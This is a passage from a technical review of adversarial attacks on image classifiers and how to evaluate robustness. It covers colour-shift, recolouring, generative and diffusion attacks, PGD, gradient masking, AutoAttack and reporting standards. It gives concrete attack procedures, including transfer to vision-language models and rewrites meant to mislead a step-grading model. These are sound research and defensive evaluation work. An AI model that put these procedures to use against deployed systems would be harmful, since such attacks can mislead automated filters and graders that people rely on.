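| Nine-layer VGG | CIFAR-10 | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| Eight-layer VGG | German traffic signs, colour | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| Eight-layer VGG | German traffic signs, greyscale | 98.12% | 12.29% |
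| Ten people | German traffic signs, colour | 98.48% | 97.31% |
| Ten people | German traffic signs, greyscale | 98.00% | 96.41% |

The networks classified negatives of traffic signs only a little more accurately than random guessing, which would get 3.76% right. The CIFAR-10 network did best, probably because its training pictures vary more. Birds come in many colours, so a network can't rely on colour to recognise one, whereas all the signs in one class look much alike. The extra training on shifted and mirrored digits cut accuracy on negatives by almost two thirds but barely changed accuracy on ordinary digits, so testing only on ordinary digits would not have revealed the drop.

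The ten people sorted a mixture of ordinary and negative signs into the classes, with an example of each class in front of them. Nobody had told them that some of the pictures were negatives. The examples make the task easier, because a person can match an eight-sided sign to the only class with that shape. But the comparison is fair, since the network is also limited to a fixed list of classes.

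In the running example, the score of the negative is

w·(1 − x) = (sum of the weights) − w·x = 0 − 1.5 = −1.5,

so the label changes. Because the weights sum to zero, the same thing happens to every picture, and the classifier is wrong on the negative of every picture it gets right. If the weights summed to +4 instead, the negative would score +2.5 and keep its label.

If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 58, nearly 390 times the 0.149 needed for an FGV attack.

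A large visible change doesn't always work. Brightening the picture by adding b to every pixel changes the score by b times the sum of the weights, and that sum is zero. Multiplying every pixel by a contrast factor c gives a score of 1.5c, which is still positive. If clipping doesn't interfere, this classifier fails completely on negatives but is immune to changes in brightness and contrast, so a result for one visible attribute is weak evidence about the others.

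### Colour shifting by random search

Hosseini and Poovendran wanted an attack that they could adjust and that left the picture looking more natural than a negative does. They relied on shape bias, the finding that people name objects by their shape more than by their colour. The attack uses a colour system called HSV, which describes each pixel by three numbers from 0 to 1:

- hue, the position on the colour wheel, with red at both 0 and 1;
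- saturation, from grey at 0 to vivid at 1;
- value, the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue levels.

The attack shifts hue and saturation and leaves value alone. Changing each pixel separately would look like noise, so every pixel gets the same shift:

1. Convert the picture to HSV.
2. On trial i, counting from 0 to 999, draw a hue shift between 0 and 1 and a saturation shift between −i/1000 and +i/1000.
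3. Add the hue shift to every pixel, wrapping round from 1 to 0. Add the saturation shift and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Convert the picture back to red, green and blue, and run the model.
5. Stop at the first wrong label, or record a failure after 1,000 trials.

The first trial changes only the hue. Later trials also shift the saturation, within a range that widens gradually because large saturation shifts make the picture grey or garish.

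A hue shift alone can far exceed the usual limits on pixel changes. For example, moving the hue of an orange pixel (red 0.8, green 0.4, blue 0.2) a third of the way round the colour wheel makes it green (red 0.2, green 0.8, blue 0.4). The red level changes by 0.6, or 153 steps on the 8-bit scale, whereas a common L∞ limit is 8 steps.

Hosseini and Poovendran tested three networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under colour shifting |
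|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network trained to resist L∞ attacks | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, also trained on colour-shifted pictures | 89.9% | 69.1% |

L∞ training gave almost no protection, which is unsurprising because it covers only small changes to each picture. Training on colour-shifted pictures helped much more but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.7 points. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that this network is probably still vulnerable to other semantic changes, since it may have learned to handle this one shift without learning to recognise shapes.

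As with random noise, the number of trials makes a large difference. The first trial fooled the ordinary VGG16 on a little over 14% of pictures, so a tester who tried one shift per picture would have reported an accuracy of about 80% instead of 5.7%. A targeted version of the attack succeeded 35.4% of the time. Each picture has nine wrong classes, so the attack could reach about three of them on average.

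A hue shift can change the pattern of light and dark in a picture, because colours with the same HSV value can differ in brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, but the standard formula for brightness (0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue) gives 0.89 for yellow and 0.11 for blue. Some of the errors may therefore come from the changes in brightness and not from the colours. For the same reason, converting the pictures to greyscale doesn't undo the attack.

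Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, kept brightness fixed. Their attack separates a picture's brightness from its colour and uses gradients to shift the colour slightly across the picture, like a badly aligned print. It fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures they used, so changing colour alone can be enough. They left out 1,467 of the 10,000 test pictures because these had too little colour to work with, and success rates for colour attacks are hard to compare unless the tests treat such pictures in the same way. Converting pictures to greyscale ought to stop this attack, but it lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures from 93.7% to 86.3%.

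Colour shifting's success rate on ImageNet varies widely. In a comparison in *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019), it changed an ordinary ResNet-50's label on 88.9% of pictures. For a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, Fazlija and colleagues reported a rate of only 14.2%. However, they had picked 2,966 pictures that the model classified correctly with the highest confidence, which are probably the hardest to attack, so the lower rate doesn't clearly show that L∞ training helps. On CIFAR-10, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues found that colour shifting worked better on a defended network (96.6%) than on the undefended one (86.7%), although the defence combined adversarial training with a different loss.

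### Recolouring one region at a time

Shifting the whole picture turns skin and sky the wrong colour along with everything else. ColorFool, the attack of Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, avoids this by treating the parts of a picture differently:

1. A separate network divides the picture into regions such as person, sky, wall and curtain.
2. People keep their original colours.
3. Sky, water and vegetation get a random new colour from a range that looks natural for them.
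4. Every other region can get any colour.
5. If the model's label hasn't changed, the attacker draws again. Early trials use only a small fraction of each colour change, and later trials use more.

The attack works in Lab, a colour system with one number for lightness and two for colour, and leaves lightness unchanged. The attacker needs only the model's predicted label.

The ImageNet tests compared it with whole-picture colour shifting and with an attack that takes repeated sign steps. In each case the attacker used ResNet-50 to make the pictures and then tried them on two other networks:

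| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sign steps | 87.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Whole-picture colour shifting | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |

The recoloured pictures fooled the other networks far more often than the sign-step pictures did, but this may not be transfer in the usual sense. If AlexNet often fails on recoloured pictures, it would fail on many of these whether or not they had first fooled ResNet-50. A fair check would be to test AlexNet on the same number of random recolourings without first selecting them on another network. The rates also count any change of label as a success, and ResNet-50 had already misclassified about 27% of the original pictures.

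Recolouring also withstands filtering better than small perturbations do. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested JPEG compression, a median filter and a reduction in the number of colour levels. Even with the most effective filter against each attack, both colour attacks still succeeded on more than 60% of pictures. These filters remove fine speckle, but recolouring makes smooth changes over large areas, such as a wall.

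### Editing attributes with a generative model

Some attributes, such as a person's age, have no simple formula in terms of pixels. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, edit them with a generative model. One of the two they used, a Fader Network, takes a photograph of a face and a list of attribute values, and redraws the face with those values. The attacker feeds its output into the classifier and searches for values that cause an error:

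1. Redraw the face with the current attribute values a, giving the picture G(x, a).
2. Compute the classifier's loss on that picture.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier and then through the generator, keeping the weights of both fixed. This gives one gradient value for each attribute.
4. Adjust the attribute values and repeat until the label changes.

Step 3 uses the same input gradient as FGS, but each attribute's gradient adds up the effects of all the pixels the attribute controls. The attacker can only create images the generator can produce.

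Joshi and colleagues print their loss formula with its two main terms in the wrong order. For any face the classifier gets right, the printed formula gives a loss of zero and no gradient, so an attack that used it would never start. The standard version subtracts the highest wrong-class score from the correct-class score, and the attacker lowers this difference until it reaches zero.

They attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female and was 99.7% accurate. On 500 test faces, they compared the gradient search with the worst of ten random settings of the same attributes:

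| Generator | Attributes edited | Accuracy under gradient search | Accuracy under random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network | eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network | age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader Network | nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network | age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| AttGAN | five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | six attributes | 39.4% | 40.4% |

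Gradient search helped a lot with Fader Networks. With AttGAN, the other generator, ten random tries did much better than gradient search on five attributes and about as well on six. Gradient search can get stuck, so a tester should run both methods and keep the worse result for each face.

Joshi and colleagues also report that their attack did better than FGS (91.6% accuracy) and repeated sign steps (26.2%) at the same L∞ distance of 1.74. Pixel values from 0 to 1 can't change by that much, so the scale was presumably −1 to 1, where 1.74 is most of the full range. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace nearly the whole picture. The repeated attack was therefore probably poorly tuned, and its 26.2% isn't good evidence that attribute edits are stronger.

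In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) learn the attributes from the data instead of naming them beforehand. Their network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and is trained to make each number control one visible property. It also separates properties that all classes share, such as the thickness of a pen stroke, from those that distinguish one class from another. The attacker changes only the shared properties, which should not change the true label. In one example, changing the thickness of a handwritten 7 makes the classifier label it a 1.

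### Combining several changes

A model may withstand each visible change separately but fail when they occur together. Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations*, combined five changes within these limits:

- hue: any shift around the colour wheel;
- saturation: multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3;
- brightness: −0.2 to +0.2 added to every pixel;
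- contrast: every pixel multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3;
- rotation: up to 10 degrees either way.

Each change has one parameter δ, and the attacker improves it with repeated sign steps:

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∂J/∂δ)),

where α is the step size and clipping keeps δ within its limits. This is the FGS rule applied to five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The order matters too, because brightening a picture and then raising its contrast gives a different result from the reverse. The attacker can therefore use a random order or search for the most damaging one.

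| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | Random order | Searched order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 95.2% | 63.5% | 47.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist L∞ attacks | 87.0% | 44.4% | 25.1% |

The network trained to resist L∞ attacks did worse than the ordinary one, and its lower starting accuracy can explain only part of the gap. A wider network trained on these combinations kept 64.0% accuracy in the searched order.

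Five combined changes left the ordinary network with 47.8% accuracy, while the 2018 colour shift, with only two parameters, left VGG16 with 5.7%. The two tests used different networks, limits and search methods. Tsai and colleagues allow saturation to change by at most 30%, while the 2018 search could remove it altogether or push it to the maximum. The sign of ∂J/∂δ gives only the direction in which to turn the hue, so an attack that follows it can settle on a shift that is more damaging than nearby shifts but not the most damaging one overall. With one or two parameters, trying many values across the whole range is simpler and more reliable.

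### Diffusion models and text prompts

Most recent generative attacks use diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes the basic loop, in which the diffusion model removes some noise at each step and the attacker then uses the target classifier's gradient to push the partly finished picture slightly towards a wrong label. Later denoising steps smooth out changes that look unnatural. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several variants. One edits many attributes at once inside the diffusion model, and another aims for the boundary between the true class and the wrong one, so that the results look like natural mistakes.

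Some of these attacks don't need an original photograph. The attacker types a description, such as "canoe", and a diffusion model generates a picture of a canoe that the classifier gets wrong. The pictures from the early denoising steps are mostly noise, so the classifier's gradient on them is a poor guide to the final picture. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore run up to four coarse denoising steps ahead, compute the gradient on that rough preview, and apply it to the current picture. They also generate the same picture without the attack and limit how much the two can differ.

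They compared their method with three earlier diffusion attacks, AdvDiff, SD-NAE and *VENOM* (2025). The success rates below are averages over six image classifiers, apparently including the one that supplied the gradients. For the coarse labels, the wrong answer has to be in a different broad category, so labelling a great white shark as a tiger shark doesn't count.

| Attack | ResNet-50 gradients, exact labels | ResNet-50 gradients, coarse labels | ConvNeXt gradients, exact labels | ConvNeXt gradients, coarse labels |
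|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 4.9% | 1.8% | 44.4% | 3.2% |
| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% | 44.6% | 45.0% |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% | 67.3% | 36.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | 62.0% | 47.9% | 75.8% | 57.4% |

The coarse labels lowered the success rate of AdvDiff with ConvNeXt gradients from 44.4% to 3.2%, so nearly all its successes with those gradients were confusions between similar classes. The success rate of Hu and colleagues' method fell by 14 to 18 percentage points.

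The pictures also worked, less often, on models that answer questions about images. The attackers computed gradients on a small CLIP model and asked the models whether each picture showed a police car, an ambulance, a taxi or a school bus. The success rate was 97.5% on the CLIP model itself, 35.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22.2% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The samples seem to have been small, since the exact figure for Qwen, 35.14%, matches 13 successes out of 37.

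Diffusion attacks that start from a photograph were less successful against a defended model. Fazlija and colleagues tried three on their L∞-trained ResNet-50, with success rates of 8.1%, 42.8% and 45.2%.

### Does the true label survive?

All these success rates assume that the edit leaves the image's true label unchanged. If it doesn't, the model's new answer may be correct. For example, shifting the hue of a red traffic light by a third of the colour wheel turns it green, so a model that then answers "green" is right. Hosseini and colleagues considered negative images to keep their original labels for digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, where the classes are very distinct, but warned that this might not hold for ImageNet, which has many closely related classes.

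Searching for a failure makes this problem worse. Suppose the classifier is perfect and 1% of random colour shifts really change what a picture shows. The classifier will give a new label only to that 1%, but a search of 1,000 independent shifts will almost certainly find one, so the tester will record a successful attack on nearly every picture. Testers therefore have to check the particular edited pictures that the model relabelled, not just that random edits usually preserve the label.

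Small edits can have the same problem. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes an attack on a text-to-image model that could change at most two letters. The attack turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop". The model drew what the new words meant, so its pictures weren't errors, and the paper concludes that such attacks must not be allowed to form new English words.

With text prompts there is no original picture, so the tester also has to check whether the diffusion model draws the right thing without an attack. In the VENOM experiments, a ResNet-50's label matched the prompt on only 40% of the pictures drawn without any attack, so a tester who counted every mismatch as a success could report a 60% success rate for an attack that did nothing. Some prompts were ambiguous, such as "drake", which can mean a duck or a dragon. Removing ambiguous labels raised the match rate to 72%.

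Hu and colleagues correct for this by counting a success only if the classifier gets the unattacked version right. They then use an automatic score to measure how similar the two versions are. This rules out bad drawings, but the score can't show that a person would give both versions the same label. Similarity scores such as PASS have the same limitation.

A second objection is that nobody would encounter a purple horse or a road sign in negative. This matters if the test is meant to predict accidental errors. A camera will produce moderate changes in brightness and colour but not a full turn of the hue, so the limits used by Tsai and colleagues are more relevant than the 2018 search. The objection matters less for a deliberate attack on a system that no person watches, such as an upload filter, where the picture only has to remain useful to whoever receives it. A tester should choose the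 limits on each attribute for one of these purposes and report them, since they restrict the size of the change as ε does in a pixel attack.

### Checking with people

Only some human checks test whether an attacked picture still belongs to its original class. Hosseini and colleagues tested this directly by asking people to choose the class of each traffic sign. Aydin and colleagues tested whether people noticed the change. They showed 77 people pairs of pictures and asked whether the second was the same as the first or slightly distorted. People answered "same" for 77.5% of the attacked pictures and for 87.0% of the pairs that really were identical, so the 77.5% should be compared with 87.0% rather than 100%. However, the study used only ten original pictures.

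Fazlija and colleagues ran the largest study, asking 346 people whether pictures looked modified or real. Each person first had to pass a test for colour blindness, because someone who can't see a colour change will underrate it. After passing a second short test of whether they understood the task, they rated 50 real and 50 attacked pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with six extra items to catch people who weren't paying attention.

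| Attack | How it edits the picture | Success on the model | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shifting (2018) | whole-picture hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | recolouring network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | realistic colours for each region | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
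| AdvPP | diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

People noticed all six attacks. An attack counted as unnoticeable only if its average rating was within 0.2 of the average for real pictures, and the smallest gap was 1.1. Fazlija and colleagues tested for this similarity directly because failing to find a significant difference in a small study doesn't prove that two sets of pictures look the same.

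The attack that fooled the model most often was also the easiest to spot, yet its pictures ranked best of the six attacks on a set of automatic quality measures. OpenAI's GPT-4o was a better substitute for human raters than those measures, but its reliability varied by attack. It rated 95% of the Natural Color Fool pictures negatively, but only 29% of the AdvPP pictures.

Nobody asked the raters what the pictures showed, so this study doesn't settle whether the original labels still applied. A person can see that a lizard has been recoloured and still call it a lizard. But Fazlija and colleagues describe the ACA pictures as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, with the main object drawn abstractly, so the original labels may well no longer apply to some of them.

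A check of the label itself could run as follows:

1. Take a random sample of the pictures that fooled the model, and mix in unaltered pictures.
2. Show each person either the original or the altered version of a picture, never both, and don't say that some are altered.
3. Ask for a label from the same list that the model uses, with an example of each class.
4. Count an attack as successful only if most people still choose the original label.
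5. Report how often people mislabel the unaltered pictures, since some of their errors have nothing to do with the attack.

If people find no changed labels in a sample of 300, the true rate among successful attacks is probably below 1%.

Two papers carefully checked other kinds of attack. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) describes images of school exercises altered to make AI models give wrong answers while students can still read the questions. People compared each image with its original without knowing which was which, and 97.8% of their definite answers judged the content to be the same. That figure excludes "unsure" answers, which a stricter check would also report. *EST-PRM* (2026) applies the idea to text by rewriting mathematical solutions to mislead a model that grades each step. Three experts reviewed 500 rewritten solutions without knowing which attack had produced them. The researchers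 excluded invalid rewrites from the final analysis, leaving 4,687 of the original 5,000.

Several of the best-known semantic attacks have no such check. Hosseini and Poovendran judged their colour-shifted pictures by eye, and Joshi and colleagues didn't ask people to label their edited faces. That omission is serious because their classifier sorts faces into male and female, and changing the nose, skin and apparent age may change which label a person would choose. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues relied on a network that predicts how much people will like a picture. On CIFAR-10, it scored the colour-shifted pictures higher than the originals, so it can't have been measuring whether the attack damaged them.

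## Checking whether a model that passes is robust

When an attack fails on a picture, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, and with noise or FGS that limit is often very loose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker who searches for one may find it quickly, although FGS searches in only one direction.

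### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest picture within the budget. For an L∞ budget the procedure is:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to each pixel.
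2. Compute the gradient at the current picture and move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip each pixel to within ε of its original value, then to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, checking the label as you go.
5. Start again from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label.

Suppose ε is 8 levels on the 8-bit scale and α is 2. A pixel that starts at +3 and keeps a positive gradient moves to +5, then +7, then +9, which clipping reduces to +8. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel moves back to +6, whereas FGS would have left it at +8.

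The PGD steps must add up to at least 2ε so that a pixel can move from one end of its allowed range to the other. Redgrave and Crum used 32 steps of ε/16, which add up to exactly 2ε. On the running example, PGD with enough steps produces the same picture as FGS, because a linear model's gradient never changes sign. PGD has an advantage only on models whose gradients change along the way.

Mądry and colleagues tested two networks that they had trained to resist PGD:

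| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGS | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

Even on these networks, the strongest attack produced an MNIST error of 10.7%, compared with 4.4% for FGS. A tester should keep adding steps and starts until accuracy stops falling.

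### Networks that pass FGS and fail PGD

The gap can be far larger on a network trained only on FGS examples. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the training data, but it still resisted FGS. *SORA* (2026) notes that accuracy under FGS rises rapidly during such a collapse.

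To see how the gradients changed, Pan compared the direction of the training attack with the direction PGD found. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.82 in a healthy network. A hundred training batches later it was 0.00, so the one-step attack no longer pointed in a useful direction. PGD with three steps of 2/255 was no better as a test, giving an accuracy of 86%.

More attack steps don't always expose the problem either. Another of Pan's collapsed networks had 74.0% accuracy under FGS and 43.2% under ten-step PGD on validation images, but 7.5% on the test set under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. High accuracy without an attack was one warning sign. Collapsed networks reached about 92%, compared with about 80% for healthy ones trained by the same method.

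The perturbation budget also matters. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a larger network trained with FGS at 8/255 had 84.89% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. With the same kind of training at 4/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.58%. A model with good accuracy under FGS may therefore be robust or not robust at all, and only testing it with a stronger attack can show which.

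### Gradient masking and its symptoms

These collapsed networks are a case of gradient masking, in which misclassified pictures exist nearby but the gradients don't lead to them. The same thing happens in the running example if the original pixels are multiples of 0.01 and the defender rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.01 before computing the score. The rounded value is constant between jumps, so backpropagation returns zero for every pixel. FGS then returns the original picture at any budget, and PGD never leaves its random starting point.

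Rounding does not make the classifier any safer. Random changes of ±0.15 per pixel fool it as often as they did without rounding. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient gets the usual FGS image, which still changes the label at ε = 0.01.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five symptoms of masking. The last column gives a first remedy to try:

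| Symptom | Why it is suspicious | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| FGS fools more pictures than PGD | repeated steps should find at least as much as one | smaller steps, more of them, more random starts |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | a white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack | replace the part of the model that blocks the gradient |
| Random noise succeeds where gradient attacks fail | a search should beat guessing | start PGD from the noisy pictures, and add an attack that needs no gradient |
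| Accuracy stays above zero under an unlimited budget | the attacker could substitute a picture of something else | look for zero gradients, and compute the loss from the raw class scores |
| A larger budget doesn't fool more pictures | it includes every perturbation the smaller one allowed | lengthen the steps along with the budget |

Two tests of LLaVA described earlier had such symptoms. In one, an iterated attack did less damage than FGS. In the other, PGD with an unlimited budget left about half the answers correct, though LLaVA may have guessed some of them.

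Mądry and colleagues mention a defence for image classifiers with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. When ε is at least 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. The reported accuracy therefore suggests that the evaluation was flawed.

The right repair depends on what spoils the gradient. Athalye and colleagues give a method for each of three causes:

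- **An operation with no useful slope, such as rounding.** Run the model normally on the forward pass, but substitute a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the operation barely changes the picture, the approximation can be to leave the picture alone, as in the example above. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.
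- **Randomness in the model.** Average the gradient over many random draws at each step, so that the attack raises the expected loss and not the loss on one lucky draw. This is expectation over transformation.
- **A long internal loop that shrinks or inflates the gradient.** Some defences repeatedly adjust the picture before classifying it. The attacker writes the picture as x = h(z), choosing h so that the loop leaves h(z) unchanged, and searches over z. The gradient then bypasses the loop.

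Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was one of the two that didn't rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack.

A model may have masked gradients even if it shows no symptoms. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automatic check that detected masking in 11 of 12 known cases, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 64% to 100%.

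### Adaptive attacks and transfer

In an adaptive attack, the tester knows how the defence works and designs the attack specifically against it. Carlini and colleagues consider this the most important part of an evaluation. People tuned the existing attacks and their default settings on earlier defences, so they may well work poorly on a new one. The tester should ask why the defence might stop a standard attack, then change the attack accordingly. If the defence is a smoothing filter, for example, the tester can usually backpropagate through the filter and the network together.

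The attack must stay within the norm and budget that the defender stated. Showing that a large L∞ perturbation breaks an L2 defence may be useful, but it doesn't refute the defender's claim.

Defenders have often missed gradient masking that simple checks would have revealed. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a plot of one defence's loss around a picture, which was full of spikes where gradient steps get stuck. Holding the random preprocessing constant made the surface much smoother, so randomness was one cause, but a significant local minimum remained. Trying to adapt an attack to the defence isn't always enough either. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) cites a study in which properly performed adaptive attacks broke thirteen published defences.

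A practical objection to adaptive attacks has been the work they require. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language models could do this work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the accuracy of one practice defence from 93.0% to 0.2%. The best listed attack on Robust ECOC, a research defence, only reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 62.9%. The models tested are now old, so their failures are poor evidence that a defence is hard to break.

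A transfer attack gives a separate check because it uses another model's gradients instead of the target's, and the result depends heavily on which model supplies them. Seven-step PGD run directly on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues left 50.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attack images came from a separately trained copy with the same PGD training, and 86.0%, almost the same as with no attack, when they came from a copy with ordinary training.

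*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a similar contrast for an adversarially trained ResNet-152. Its accuracy was 61.05% on clean pictures, 47.75% on adversarial pictures made with an ordinary DenseNet-121, and 8.00% on those made with an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. A tester should therefore transfer pictures from a model trained as much like the target as possible. If the transferred pictures lower accuracy more than PGD on the target itself, the target's gradients are suspect.

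### Standard attack ensembles

AutoAttack is the usual ensemble for image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

- an untargeted version of PGD, called APGD, that adjusts its own step size and raises the ordinary loss;
- a targeted APGD with a loss based on the differences between class scores, which still works when the model is extremely confident;
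- FAB-T, a targeted attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation;
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so testers can't weaken it by choosing bad ones. On Pan's healthy networks, FAB-T and Square lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 points beyond the two APGD attacks. If Square fools the model on many images where APGD fails, the tester should check for gradient masking.

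Models usually have higher accuracy under PGD alone than under AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares hundred-step PGD with AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 4/255. For eleven robust networks, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points higher under PGD. Such gaps can change a ranking. A wide ResNet beat the small transformer XCiT-S12 under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but fell slightly behind it under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). The AutoAttack difference is only seven images, so the two are best treated as tied.

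Shortened versions of AutoAttack also slightly overestimate robustness. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a shortened version, run on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, gave accuracies about 0.5 points above the published ones.

### Counting the worst case over several attacks

An attacker can try several attacks on a picture and use whichever works, so a picture should count as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose a tester runs four attacks on ten pictures, with the same norm and budget throughout:

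| Picture | No attack | Noise | FGS | PGD | Transfer | Survives everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | no |
| 3 | right | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| 6 | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | no |
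| 7 | right | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 8 | right | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 9 | right | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 10 | wrong | – | – | – | – | no |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **90%** | **70%** | **50%** | **70%** | **30%** |

The worst-case accuracy is 30%, lower than the 50% accuracy under PGD, the strongest single attack. Averaging accuracy over the four attacks would give 70%, which doesn't describe any attacker. FGS and transfer succeeded on pictures 5 and 7, where PGD failed, so the tester should rerun PGD with more steps and starts.

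The 30% can't be calculated from the separate accuracies. The four attacks caused eight failures on nine pictures, so between one and five pictures could have survived, depending on how much the failures overlapped. Testers therefore need to save each attack's result for every picture. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls a combined figure of this kind "ensemble accuracy" and reports it beside the results for each attack.

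### What a report should contain

1. **The pictures attacked.** Attack only those the model classifies correctly, and count the rest as errors. Give the clean accuracy as well.
2. **The norm and the budget.** Include the pixel scale, and say whether the attack came before or after preprocessing.
3. **The attacks.** Give the loss, the number and size of the steps, the number of starts and the software version. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that unchecked attack code and unequal computing budgets can bias comparisons. They built AttackBench to rank implementations under equal conditions.
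4. **Accuracy at a fixed budget, kept separate from the smallest successful perturbation.** The two can rank models differently. Suppose half of model A's pictures need a perturbation of 0.001 and half need 0.1, while all of model B's need 0.03. Model A has the larger average, 0.0505, but at a budget of 0.02 it keeps only 50% accuracy and model B keeps 100%.
5. **The worst case over all attacks, picture by picture.**
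6. **The number of pictures and the uncertainty.** With accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin is about ±3.1 points for 1,000 pictures and ±1 point for 10,000.

That margin covers only the choice of pictures. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs. Without a safeguard that Pan later added, two of four runs of one method collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and the other two reached about 50.7%, so the average of 29.1% is far from the result of any run. Pan points out that even the four successful runs with the safeguard are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

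### The leading results in 2026

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the most robust model in each of its four main categories as of July:

| Pictures | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
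| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

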